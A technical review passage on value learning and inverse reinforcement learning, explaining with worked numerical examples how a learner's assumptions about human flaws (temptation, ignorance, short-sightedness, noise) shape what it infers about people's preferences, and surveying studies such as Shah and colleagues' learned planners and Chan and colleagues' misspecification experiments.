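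Inferring the parameters from behaviour is still an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a prior that the researcher writes down, and the network only makes it fast. Training took ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples for a typical set of 60 trials took ten seconds. A researcher can therefore try another prior in seconds, as long as the new values stay within the range on which the network trained. However, the researcher must specify how the parameters produce actions, whereas the observers in *Machine Theory of Mind* had no such formula.

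Straub and colleagues applied the method to people's responses in three experiments on perception and movement. They also found that prior beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart. Someone who keeps throwing a ball short of a target may mistakenly expect the target to be closer than it is, or may partly prefer a short throw because it takes less effort.

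## How the mix of flaws decides what counts as a mistake

A Bayesian learner can calculate the probability that a short throw was a mistake rather than a way to save effort. That probability depends partly on the learner's prior for how common each kind of thrower is.

### The probability of a mistake

Let x be the observed behaviour and a one action in it. The learner's posterior covers pairs of a reward function R and a planner p. The probability that a was a mistake is the total weight of the pairs under which a was not the best action:

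P(a was a mistake | x) = sum of P(R, p | x) over all pairs (R, p) for which a was not the best action, given R and the true facts

where P(R, p | x) ∝ P(R, p) · P(x | R, p)

P(R, p) is the share of demonstrators with reward function R and planner p. The designer of a hand-written model sets these shares, while a network learns them from its training population. If rewards and flaws are independent, P(R, p) splits into P(R) · P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner cannot infer P(p) from behaviour.

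Whether a was the best action depends on the reward function and the facts, and not on the planner. A café-lover who gives in to doughnuts and one who walks into the doughnut shop by accident have made the same mistake. The planner matters because it determines how well each reward function fits the behaviour. (In the examples below, the undiscounted rewards decide which action was best.)

The same posterior also shows which kind of mistake is most likely. This is useful because someone who lacks information needs different help from someone who lacks willpower. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of mistake in its account of how people infer goals from flawed behaviour. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or carry out an action it never planned.

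### One walk, five populations

The numbers in this example are invented. A person sets out on the road to the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop near the end of the road. An identical doughnut shop is closer to the start. For each type of planner, half the simulated demonstrators prefer the café and half prefer doughnuts. The table gives the probability that each kind of demonstrator takes this walk.

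| Planner | Prefers the café | Prefers doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, apart from random slips | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Tempted by doughnuts when close to them | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Unaware of the nearer doughnut shop | 0.02 | 0.60 |

A rational café-lover would have walked on to the café, and a rational doughnut-lover would have gone to the nearer shop, so either would take this walk only by mistake. The mistake is slightly more likely for the doughnut-lover, because it adds only a few steps.

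If 30 per cent of the demonstrators are tempted and the rest are rational, the walk has a probability of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.194 among café-lovers and 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.041 among doughnut-lovers. The probability that the person prefers the café is then 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.041), or 0.83. Other mixes give very different probabilities for the same walk.

| Rational | Tempted | Unaware | Probability that the person prefers the café |
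|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.09 |

The person made two decisions on this walk, and in this population exactly one of them was a mistake. If they prefer the café, the mistake was turning into the doughnut shop at the end. If they prefer doughnuts, it was taking the café road at the start, when a nearer doughnut shop was open. When 30 per cent of the population are tempted and none are unaware, the learner assigns an 83 per cent probability to the mistake being at the end. When 30 per cent are unaware and none are tempted, it assigns a 91 per cent probability to the mistake being at the start.

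With only rational and tempted agents, the café becomes the likelier preference once about 5 per cent are tempted, because a tempted café-lover is twelve times as likely to take this walk as a rational doughnut-lover. The probability of a café preference rises fastest when the tempted share is small. Raising that share from 0 to 10 per cent moves the probability from 0.29 to 0.62, while raising it from 30 to 60 per cent moves it only from 0.83 to 0.92. In a case like this, the answer is more sensitive to whether a rare flaw affects 1 per cent or 6 per cent of the population than to the share of a common one, though a designer might reasonably spend the most effort on the common flaws.

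The learner is certain that the person made a mistake only because the designer left out everyone for whom the whole walk was right. When Evans and colleagues asked people about a similar walk, some suggested that the walker simply preferred the farther shop's doughnuts. Suppose 10 per cent of the population were rational agents with that preference, who take this walk 60 per cent of the time, and the other 90 per cent had the mix in the fourth row. The probability that the walk contained no mistake would then rise from zero to 31 per cent.

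### The same walk again, with the nearer shop known

Now suppose the person passes a sign for the nearer doughnut shop and then takes the same walk again. Unaware agents would now know about the shop and act like rational ones, so they would be unlikely to take this walk, but tempted café-lovers would still be likely to. The next table keeps the share of unaware agents at 30 per cent and varies the share of tempted ones. The third walk repeats the second.

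| Tempted | Café preferred, after one walk | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

If 10 per cent of the simulated demonstrators are tempted, the learner reverses its conclusion after the second walk. If 1 per cent are, it does so after the third. If none are, the same walks push the learner the other way, because it can explain them only as slips, and a doughnut-lover is more likely to make each slip. Every further walk then multiplies the odds for the café by 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4.

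Good data can therefore correct a share that is too low, but not a share of zero. If the person really is a tempted café-lover, the sign made the last learner more wrong, even though it was the right test to separate temptation from ignorance.

### A flaw that is missing

A persistent flaw that the learner has no hypothesis for tends to end up in the reward function, as the smoker's did.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans ran a small simulation of this for an essay in the Alignment Forum's series on value learning. A woman has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. One version of the learner assumes she plans optimally apart from random noise, while the other allows that she may also discount hyperbolically.

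After six days of delay, the first version assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, meaning that finishing it is worth less to her than the effort it takes. The second version never assigns this a high probability. When she finally writes the paper, the first version's estimate jumps back to roughly where it started. An optimal planner would have done the work on the first day or not at all, so the only explanation left is that her choices were very noisy, and such choices give little evidence of what she wants.

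A designer watching the inferred noise level could at least treat that jump as a warning. But there is no such warning when the person never finishes the paper. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two versions.

Their essay gives other examples in which the missing hypothesis is a lack of information or memory. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a learner that assumes they knew everything relevant infers that they wanted a walk. Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the learner infers that they like resetting them. Few designers would think to include forgetfulness among the flaws, and it is hard to simulate a memory that loses some strings of characters and keeps others.

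A helper that acts on such an inference can do harm. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models agents whose decisions come partly from a fast, automatic process and partly from slow deliberation. Standard IRL assumes a rational agent, so it could infer the wrong goals for them and recommend interventions that leave them worse off. In the restaurant example, a helper that thought the person was an uninformed doughnut-lover would point out the nearer doughnut shop. If the person actually preferred the café but was prone to temptation, this advice would lead them to the doughnuts sooner.

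### A flaw that is too common

The opposite error is easier to see with a doughnut shop next to the person's front door. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that rational café-lovers stop there on 10 per cent of days, while tempted café-lovers and all doughnut-lovers stop on 90 per cent. After a few weeks of almost daily visits, the learner can rule out the rational café-lovers. The remaining candidates are tempted café-lovers and doughnut-lovers, who visit equally often. If a share t of the population is tempted and preferences are evenly split, the probability that the person prefers the café settles at

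t / (1 + t)

This is 9 per cent when a tenth of the population is tempted and 47 per cent when nine tenths are. In the second case, even if someone ate doughnuts happily every day for a year, the learner would still assign an almost even chance that every visit was a mistake.

An over-represented flaw cancels the visits as evidence, but does not by itself push the learner towards the café. The learner falls back on whatever it assumed about people's tastes, which here was an even split. If the designer had also made 80 per cent of the demonstrators café-lovers, perhaps because people ought to value their health, the probability that this person prefers the café would be 78 per cent after a year of doughnuts. That figure would reflect the designer's opinion of what people should want, although it would look like a finding about this person.

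*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets the rationality coefficient separately for each preference label, according to how likely the label is to be biased. The paper acknowledges that there is "always a moral dilemma" in reinterpreting the preferences people express, but defends its method on the grounds that it does so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This restriction is sensible but only partly answers the worry, because an experiment can show that a bias exists without showing how often it explains choices outside the laboratory, and that frequency determines how many real preferences the learner treats as mistakes.

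### Explanations that behaviour cannot separate

The odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first explanation than under the second. If both predict the same behaviour, the multiplier is 1, so the odds stay at the value set by the population of simulated demonstrators.

A map with a route that avoids the doughnuts would help distinguish the tempted café-lover from the doughnut-lover, because some tempted café-lovers would take that route and no doughnut-lover would want to. Other pairs act alike on every map. For example, the loss-averse planner of Chan and colleagues behaves exactly like a flawless planner with a different reward function. Suppose a learner has narrowed a person down to these two agents. If the designer made them equally common, the learner will always give each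 a probability of 50 per cent. If the designer made one nine times as common as the other, the learner will always give that one 90 per cent.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result of this kind for a user who keeps choosing among options with unknown success rates and learns from the outcomes. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and perceives a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to have a rate of

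ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes, so u = 1 and v = 0.5. Two options with true success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 then seem to succeed at rates of 0.9 and 0.7. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed at those rates sees the same pattern of outcomes and makes each choice with the same probability, so an observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, Biechy and colleagues found that even the best possible classifier was right 50 per cent of the time.

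This theorem is about confusing a bias with a different environment, but it also applies to preferences if "success" means that the user enjoyed a film. Suppose one user enjoys 40 per cent of the documentaries they watch and misremembers half of the others as enjoyable, while another user enjoys 70 per cent and remembers them all correctly. Both viewing histories show 70 per cent enjoyed, so a learner's estimate of either user's enjoyment depends on how many forgetful viewers its training population contained.

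An observer who also sees the outcomes can tell the users apart, and interfering with the outcomes sometimes works too. Biechy and colleagues consider a second bias, confirmation bias, in which users discount bad results more when they already expect good ones. When the observer forced an option to fail repeatedly, unbiased users gave up on it and biased users kept choosing it, so the observer could tell the two groups apart with little error after 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use, and say that fabricating outcomes for people should be strictly prohibited. Forced failures may also fail to expose the first kind of bias, because a user who misses some successes but always recognises a failure reacts to them just like the unbiased counterpart. Whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question.

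### Flaws that go with particular tastes

So far, tempted and unaware agents have liked the café as often as everyone else. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly kept flaws and preferences separate by training their observer on 120 neural-network agents, ten for each combination of three kinds of agent and four favourite objects. For the blind agents, whose favourites it could not infer, the observer kept an even prior over the four objects. If most of the blind agents in training had preferred the same object, the observer would presumably have predicted that every new blind agent would prefer it too.

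A correlation between flaws and preferences would change how the learner interprets mistakes. In an invented population of 1,000 demonstrators, 300 are short-sighted, and 240 of those prefer doughnuts. Of the other 700, 260 prefer doughnuts, so preferences are evenly split overall. The learner watches a new demonstrator put off filling in a form until a late fee arrives, and correctly concludes that they are short-sighted. It then gives an 80 per cent probability that they prefer doughnuts, before it has seen them make any choice about food.

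The stranger then stops at the doughnut shop by the front door. A short-sighted agent would stop there whichever food it preferred, so the visit is no evidence of taste, and the learner puts the probability of a mistake at 20 per cent. It would have been 50 per cent if the designer had split the short-sighted agents evenly by food preference. Because the learner has picked up this stereotype, it is least likely to detect the mistake in short-sighted people, who are the most prone to it.

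A correlation between tastes and flaws in the population is not necessarily an error. Impatient people may really have a sweeter tooth, and if they do, a learner that expects this will be right more often. Evans and colleagues assumed in their prior that tastes and flaws are independent, which is also an assumption about people. The true correlation is difficult to measure because doing so would require first separating people's tastes from their flaws.

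A flaw can also correlate with a preference by accident. If a rare flaw affects only 30 agents in a training set and each has an even chance of preferring the café, the chance that they split at least 60–40 one way or the other is 36 per cent. A network can learn that imbalance as if it were a fact about the flaw. Drawing new agents throughout training averages the imbalance out. Giving every flaw the same set of reward functions, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with favourite objects, also removes it.

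### Has anyone varied the mix?

No published experiment appears to have trained a preference learner on simulated populations that differ only in the share of each flaw, then measured how its interpretation of the same behaviour changes. The effects of intermediate shares described above follow from Bayes' rule and from evidence that networks absorb their training population as a prior, but they have not been measured in a trained preference learner.

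The most direct evidence comes from comparing models with and without a flaw, as Evans and colleagues did in the restaurant grid and Steinhardt and Evans did with procrastination. Both studies used hand-written models and invented behaviour.

Other experiments vary something close to the mix. Rabinowitz and colleagues varied the whole training population only in experiments with random agents, which had no goals and so could not make mistakes. They reported results for only one share of effort-averse agents. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* varies how strong a bias is, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* varies which bias the demonstrator has. Ghosal and colleagues gave one simulated person two flaws at once, short-sightedness and a focus on extreme moments, which is a mix within a person rather than across a population.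 *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) varies the share of biased labels in the training data for a judge of chatbot answers.

The closest study with real people is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* by Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026). They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing data from 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward function and several planners that look different distances ahead, for example 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road crossing. It gives every planner the same weight while learning the reward. It estimates which planner people resemble in each situation only after the reward and the planners are fixed.

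The method predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes people plan over the full horizon. The two methods still inferred rewards that were consistent with each other. This suggests that in some tasks the assumed planning depth may affect the inferred reward less than the restaurant example implies, though nobody knows these people's true rewards. Kim and colleagues also tried estimating the mix and the reward together, but preferred estimating them separately because that version imitated people better. In the separate version, evidence that people look only two steps ahead in heavy traffic cannot change the inferred reward.

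## Learning the demonstrator's planning instead of assuming it

Kim and colleagues used data to determine which planner people resemble, but they had to write the planners first. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to learn the planner itself, so that nobody would have to list the flaws in advance.

Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helper that acted on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

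Shah and colleagues represent the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's, so any consistent flaw ends up in the network's weights. The learner then searches for the reward function that makes the trained planner reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

Since the planner and the reward cannot be separated using behaviour alone, the method needs extra assumptions. One is that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. In a podcast interview by Filan (2020), Shah said he could not define this formally, because a rule that plans one way on one map and differently on the next is technically also a single planner. In practice, he used one network for all the maps and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions.

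### A planner that training can adjust

The network is a *value iteration network* (VIN), a design by Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*. It carries out the Bellman update in a form that training can change. In each round, it computes for every square s and action a

Q(s, a) = sum over the squares n around s of [u(a, n) · R(n) + w(a, n) · V(n)]

and then sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a). The sum is a *convolution*, which applies the same small block of weights at every square of the grid.

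The weights w encode the planner's beliefs about what each action does. Suppose a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips up or down with probability 0.1 each, and the discount is 0.9. An accurate planner gives a weight of 0.72 to the square on the right and 0.09 to each of the squares above and below. An overconfident planner that assumes a success probability of 0.97 gives them weights of about 0.87 and 0.01. Training can turn the first set of weights into the second without anyone naming overconfidence as a possible flaw.

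Because the weights are the same at every grid position, they cannot encode that a wall blocks one particular move. Tamar and colleagues found that their network handled walls by giving them a strongly negative reward on an internal map. On new 16-by-16 grids, it reached the goal 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.6 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network.

Each round carries information about rewards only one square further. Shah and colleagues used ten rounds on 14-by-14 grids, whose opposite corners are at least 26 steps apart. Tamar and colleagues had used 20 rounds for 16-by-16 grids in one experiment. Shah told Filan he thought his network's horizon was too short for it to represent value iteration exactly.

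### Running the planner backwards

A planner with only two adjustable numbers is enough to show how the learner finds a reward. Suppose a person chooses doughnuts over the café 73 per cent of the time when they are near the doughnut shop, and 5 per cent of the time when they are near the café. The planner has a bonus b for whichever food is nearer and a factor s that multiplies the rewards. The logarithm of the odds of choosing doughnuts is then

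s · [r(doughnut) − r(café)] + b near the doughnut shop

s · [r(doughnut) − r(café)] − b near the café

The observed percentages correspond to log odds of 1 and −3, so b is 2 and s · [r(doughnut) − r(café)] is −1.

If the learner has already inferred from other tasks that s = 1 and b = 2, it can hold the planner fixed and adjust only the rewards. With equal rewards to start, the planner predicts that the person will choose doughnuts 88 per cent of the time near the doughnut shop and 12 per cent near the café. Both figures are too high, so *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error, lowers the doughnuts' reward and raises the café's. It stops when the café is worth 1 more than the doughnuts. So the person prefers the café, even though they usually choose doughnuts when they are near the doughnut shop.

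If the learner isn't given s, the same behaviour also fits s = −1 and a preference for doughnuts. This is the sign reversal again. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of ruling it out.

Their first algorithm trains the planner on tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and then infers the rewards in the remaining tasks. Filan suggested that experimenters could obtain known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets, since a second ticket doubles the chance of winning and so should be worth exactly as much as the first. This works only if people treat probabilities correctly, which a method that learns the planner should not have to assume.

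The second algorithm has no known rewards and assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Simulate optimal agents on random grids with random rewards, and train the planner network to imitate them.
2. Freeze the planner and infer rewards from the real demonstrator's behaviour.
3. Starting from that planner and those rewards, adjust both together to fit the behaviour more closely.

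In the small example, training on the simulated optimal agents would set s to 1 and b to 0. The third step can then raise b to explain why the person favours nearby food. It is unlikely to reverse s, because s would have to pass through zero, where the rewards have no effect on the predictions and the fit is worse. A real network has far more weights and could reverse the effect of the rewards in other ways, so the example doesn't prove that the method works.

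Only the network's starting point reflects the assumption of near-optimality, so the assumption's influence depends on how long training lasts and how large the steps are. Filan suggested penalising the network for moving away from the weights of an optimal planner. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said he had used the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of.

### Twelve demonstrators

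Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. They used six planners: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. They ran each planner with and without Boltzmann noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

For each demonstrator, the learner received 8,000 complete policies, one per grid. The first algorithm trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The second received all 8,000 without rewards, plus 7,000 policies from simulated optimal agents. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network only on optimal agents or only on Boltzmann agents, then used it to infer the rewards of all twelve demonstrators.

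The main score is the true reward that a perfect planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives the share of the demonstrator's actions that the inferred planner and reward predicted correctly after the walls moved. All figures are averages over demonstrators, and each demonstrator's score is an average of ten runs.

| Planner | Reward, six demonstrators without noise | Reward, six noisy demonstrators | Reward, all twelve | Actions predicted |
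|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87% | 47% | 67.0% | 59% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75% | 85% | 79.7% | 59% |
| Network trained with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% | 60% |
| Simulated start, then joint training | 87% | 86% | 86.4% | 61% |
| Simulated start, then alternating training | 84% | 86% | 85.0% | 61% |
| Joint training without the start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% | 69% |
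| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 71.9% | 24% |

The version without the simulated start predicted actions best for all twelve demonstrators but was the worst of these methods at inferring rewards, so predictive accuracy would have been a misleading way to choose among them. Its inferred rewards scored 2.6 per cent, about what pursuing a random reward function would earn, since rewards in these grids are roughly symmetric around zero. The score was the same for every demonstrator, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the network saw. The network apparently fitted the behaviour by changing only the planner.

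Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than the assumption of near-optimality. On average, known rewards added only three percentage points over joint training. The exceptions were the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, for which known rewards gave about 99 per cent and joint training gave 76 and 77 per cent.

Shah and colleagues are inconsistent about which version of the second algorithm they mean. They describe it as training the planner and rewards jointly, but the score they quote for it with optimal demonstrators, 86.2 per cent, is from the version that alternates between the two. Joint training scored 88.5 per cent. They also write that both learning methods did better than either assumption on noisy hyperbolic discounters. That is true of the alternating version, but joint training scored slightly below the network trained on Boltzmann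 agents when the demonstrator was noisy and naive. The two versions perform similarly enough on average that the main conclusions hold for either.

### Trained on one population, tested on another

The first two rows of the table are the closest this experiment comes to a change of population, since they use the same network and training method and differ only in the simulated agents.

| Network's training population | Tested on optimal demonstrators | Tested on Boltzmann demonstrators |
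|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Boltzmann agents | 73.9% | 90.7% |

A learner that assumes perfect planning but observes a noisy demonstrator does much worse than one that assumes noise but observes a perfect planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with random-action agents. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator never makes mistakes, it can explain a random step only through the rewards. The exact planner, which also assumed almost no noise, scored 8.7 per cent on the Boltzmann demonstrators, so the failure comes from the assumption rather than the neural network.

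But noise was not always this damaging. The network trained on optimal agents still scored 87 per cent with the noisy underconfident demonstrator and 78 per cent with the noisy short-sighted one. Each training population contained only one kind of agent, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would infer if, for example, 10 per cent of its training agents were noisy.

The systematic flaws, which were the point of the study, mattered much less. Without noise, the network trained on optimal agents did as well on average as the one trained with known rewards. Shah and colleagues suggest that it is often enough to find the square with the highest reward, go there and stay. A tempted agent may stop at a smaller reward on the way, but its policy also covers the squares beside the largest reward, where it makes the right choice. The score is therefore a weak test of whether a learner can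 tell mistakes from preferences. A stronger test would need tasks in which misreading a temptation leads the helper to the wrong place.

### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues measured how much the network lowers the score by replacing it with an exact planner that still allowed gradient descent. For optimal demonstrators, the score rose from about 87 per cent to 98.1 per cent. They conclude that this loss "dwarfs" the benefit of learning the planner, and that agents will need a compromise between relying on learned planners and relying on known human biases.

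The table supports a weaker conclusion. Learning the planner with known rewards gained an average of 9.8 points over the better of the two assumed populations, while the approximation reduced performance by a similar amount, about 11 points, on optimal demonstrators. The exact planner won easily on the demonstrators without noise, even though it modeled five of the six incorrectly, but it lost by a larger margin on the noisy ones. The comparison lacks an exact planner that allows for noise, which Shah told Filan he would expect to do better than the network trained on Boltzmann agents.

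By then he also had a higher opinion of the Boltzmann model overall. He thought its important properties were that it gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely, though he still expected it to produce wrong inferences from systematic mistakes. He was "not at all convinced" that his paper would matter for aligning very capable AI. He preferred systems that ask people what they want, check plans with them, and use passive observation for a small part of the evidence.

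The original paper acknowledges that its tasks are simple and simulated. The learned planner can also represent only some false beliefs. Moves have the same effects in every grid, so the network can learn one distorted version of those effects. Shah pointed out that this is different from a person looking at a particular place and misjudging it.

### Better planners and simpler ones

Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as trainable planners did, and those planners have improved. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that VINs often get stuck at a local peak of their value map and stop moving, and criticises the design for allowing every action in every square. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) addresses the extra computation that long plans require in a standard VIN, where a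 longer plan needs more rounds and training has to work back through all of them.

Implicit differentiation avoids this by using the equation that the final values satisfy. If an agent can stay on a square and collect r at every step, and the discount is 0.9, the square's value V satisfies V = r + 0.9 · V. So V = 10r, and raising r by 1 raises V by 10. Ten rounds of value iteration from zero reach only 6.5r.

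*Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a value iteration network that can solve 100-by-100 mazes, which typically take thousands of planning steps. No published study appears to have repeated the 2019 reward-inference experiment with such a planner. Using one should reduce the approximation error, but a more powerful planner can also fit more behaviour without relying on the rewards, which was the problem with joint training.

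Schwarzer and colleagues' direct method, which outputs a reward without learning a planner, has since come close to the maximum on the same benchmark. The policies must therefore have contained enough information to find good rewards, and much of the 2019 algorithms' shortfall came from the planner network or from running it backwards. But the direct method doesn't produce a description of the demonstrator's flaws.

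Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, keep the planner but make it simpler. They object that a neural planner requires several environments and that nobody can interpret it. They want to learn how flexible a doctor's decisions are, or how optimistic the doctor's beliefs are. In their framework, the designer fixes some parameters of the planner as the standard of good behaviour and infers the rest. The framework cannot detect a flaw that has no parameter, which brings back part of the problem that learning the planner was supposed to avoid.

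Jacob and colleagues infer only how much computing each agent does before it acts. In their maze simulation, they recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and attributed the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards. So even a nearly correct account of the flaw left the preferences uncertain. They also applied the method to nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out. The inferred budgets suggested that the weakest players described colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret them. However, the method's predictions were correct 84.0 per cent of the time, barely better than the 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann model.

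Even a learner that knows the demonstrator's rewards can't infer every flaw equally well. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers whose rewards the learner knew, and used 125 trips to estimate what each driver tended to overlook. Their estimates were more accurate for biases about traffic cones, where the penalty for a collision was 10, than for biases about parked cars, where it was 100. Drivers attend to a parked car despite a bias against noticing it, because ignoring it risks such a large penalty, so their trips contain little evidence of the bias. A bias that doesn't affect the driving can't mislead a learner on those roads, but it might on roads where the penalties are different.

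### A prior over habits

A learner could start with a prior over the policies a person might have, instead of learning one planner for everyone. Laidlaw and Dragan propose the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, in which a person chooses a whole policy π with probability proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who has chosen a bad one keeps to it. If someone has taken route A for four days, the model predicts route A for the fifth day, even if route B is better.

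Computing this prior requires the reward function but no human data. Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that turns a random vector into a policy, rewarding it for producing policies that score highly and differ from one another. They use it to generate thousands of simulated players, then train a second network to predict each player's next action from the earlier ones. After observing a real Overcooked player for less than three minutes, the second network predicted that player's actions nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people.

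They left reward inference to future work, but the formula can be used to work out what would change. Suppose a person takes route A four days in a row, and the learner's two hypotheses are that they prefer A by a margin of 1 or prefer B by a margin of 1, with β = 1. If the person chooses afresh every day, the four trips are evidence for a preference for A by about 55 to 1. If they chose once, by the same margin, and then repeated that choice out of habit, the evidence is only 2.7 to 1, and it would be the same after four hundred trips. A learner with this prior would still lean towards the conclusion that a daily smoker wants to smoke, but it would not become more certain with each cigarette.

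## What happens when the assumed flaw is right, wrong or only close

Chan and colleagues used their eight flawed planners to measure how much worse a learner does when its model of the planner is wrong. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps, computed the exact posterior, and was scored by log loss, where lower is better. A learner that ignored the behaviour and gave every reward function a probability of 1/64 would score ln 64, or 4.16.

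### When the learner knows the flaw

Chan and colleagues first gave the learner the demonstrator's true planner. With enough data, every flaw except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfect planner, which they had expected to reveal the most about its rewards. With 30 steps, the most revealing demonstrator was an optimist (ω = 3.16), followed by one with n = 0.1 in the formula for the illusion of control and one with Boltzmann noise at β = 10. An n below 1 is the opposite of that illusion, since the demonstrator thinks its actions make little difference to what happens.

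This comparison used each flaw at its best strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows only that a flaw can help.

A flaw can help an observer infer what a demonstrator cares about. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver that wants to move into the right-hand lane, between two slower cars, without losing speed. They gave the penalty for losing speed four different weights. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars at every weight. Drivers that planned only three or five steps ahead also merged when the weight was low, but went off the road to overtake when it was high enough. An observer who sees a short-sighted driver go off the road learns that it cares about speed, but can't tell from the far-sighted driver's merge whether that driver does.

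*Mutual information* measures this difference. If H(R) is the uncertainty about the reward function beforehand, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the policy π, then

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

For four equally likely weights, H(R) is ln 4, or 1.39.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
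| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Seeing whether the driver overtook would provide ln 2, or 0.693, nats of information if two of the four weights made it overtake, and 0.562 nats if only one did. The figures for the short horizons are close to these values, so the learner seems to have learned only which of two groups the weight belonged to.

Chan and colleagues also proved that noisy behaviour can be more informative about the reward than perfect planning. Suppose one action has a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfect planner always takes the first action, so its behaviour contains no information about θ. A Boltzmann planner with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1, 88 per cent if θ is 2 and 95 per cent if θ is 3. Each value of θ produces a different policy, so the policy identifies θ exactly.

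The proof assumes that the learner has the policy's exact probabilities. A learner that is given only choices may need a great many of them, because errors can be rare. At θ = 10 the planner makes about 4.5 errors in 100,000 choices, and at θ = 11 about 1.7.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reached a related result for people who are still learning what they like. They considered a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. An observer can do well at finding this person's best option by assuming it is the one they chose last, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much they value the other options. If a viewer ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether comedies are a close second. If the viewer instead settles into Boltzmann choice, they keep choosing comedies now and then, and the observer can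 recover the rewards from how often they choose each genre, once the overall level of the rewards is fixed.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, because the robot might learn more that way. This would work only if the robot had a precise model of their short-sightedness.

### When the learner assumes noise instead

Chan and colleagues then replaced the true planner with the usual assumption that every demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10. The damage from this wrong assumption was far greater than the differences between flaws, and the result could be worse than the prior.

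One example is a grid of ice and holes with a small reward near the bottom and a larger one at the top. A demonstrator that plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom reward because its plans don't reach the top one. A Boltzmann planner would take that path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann planner therefore concludes that the two rewards are similar, although the demonstrator never compared them.

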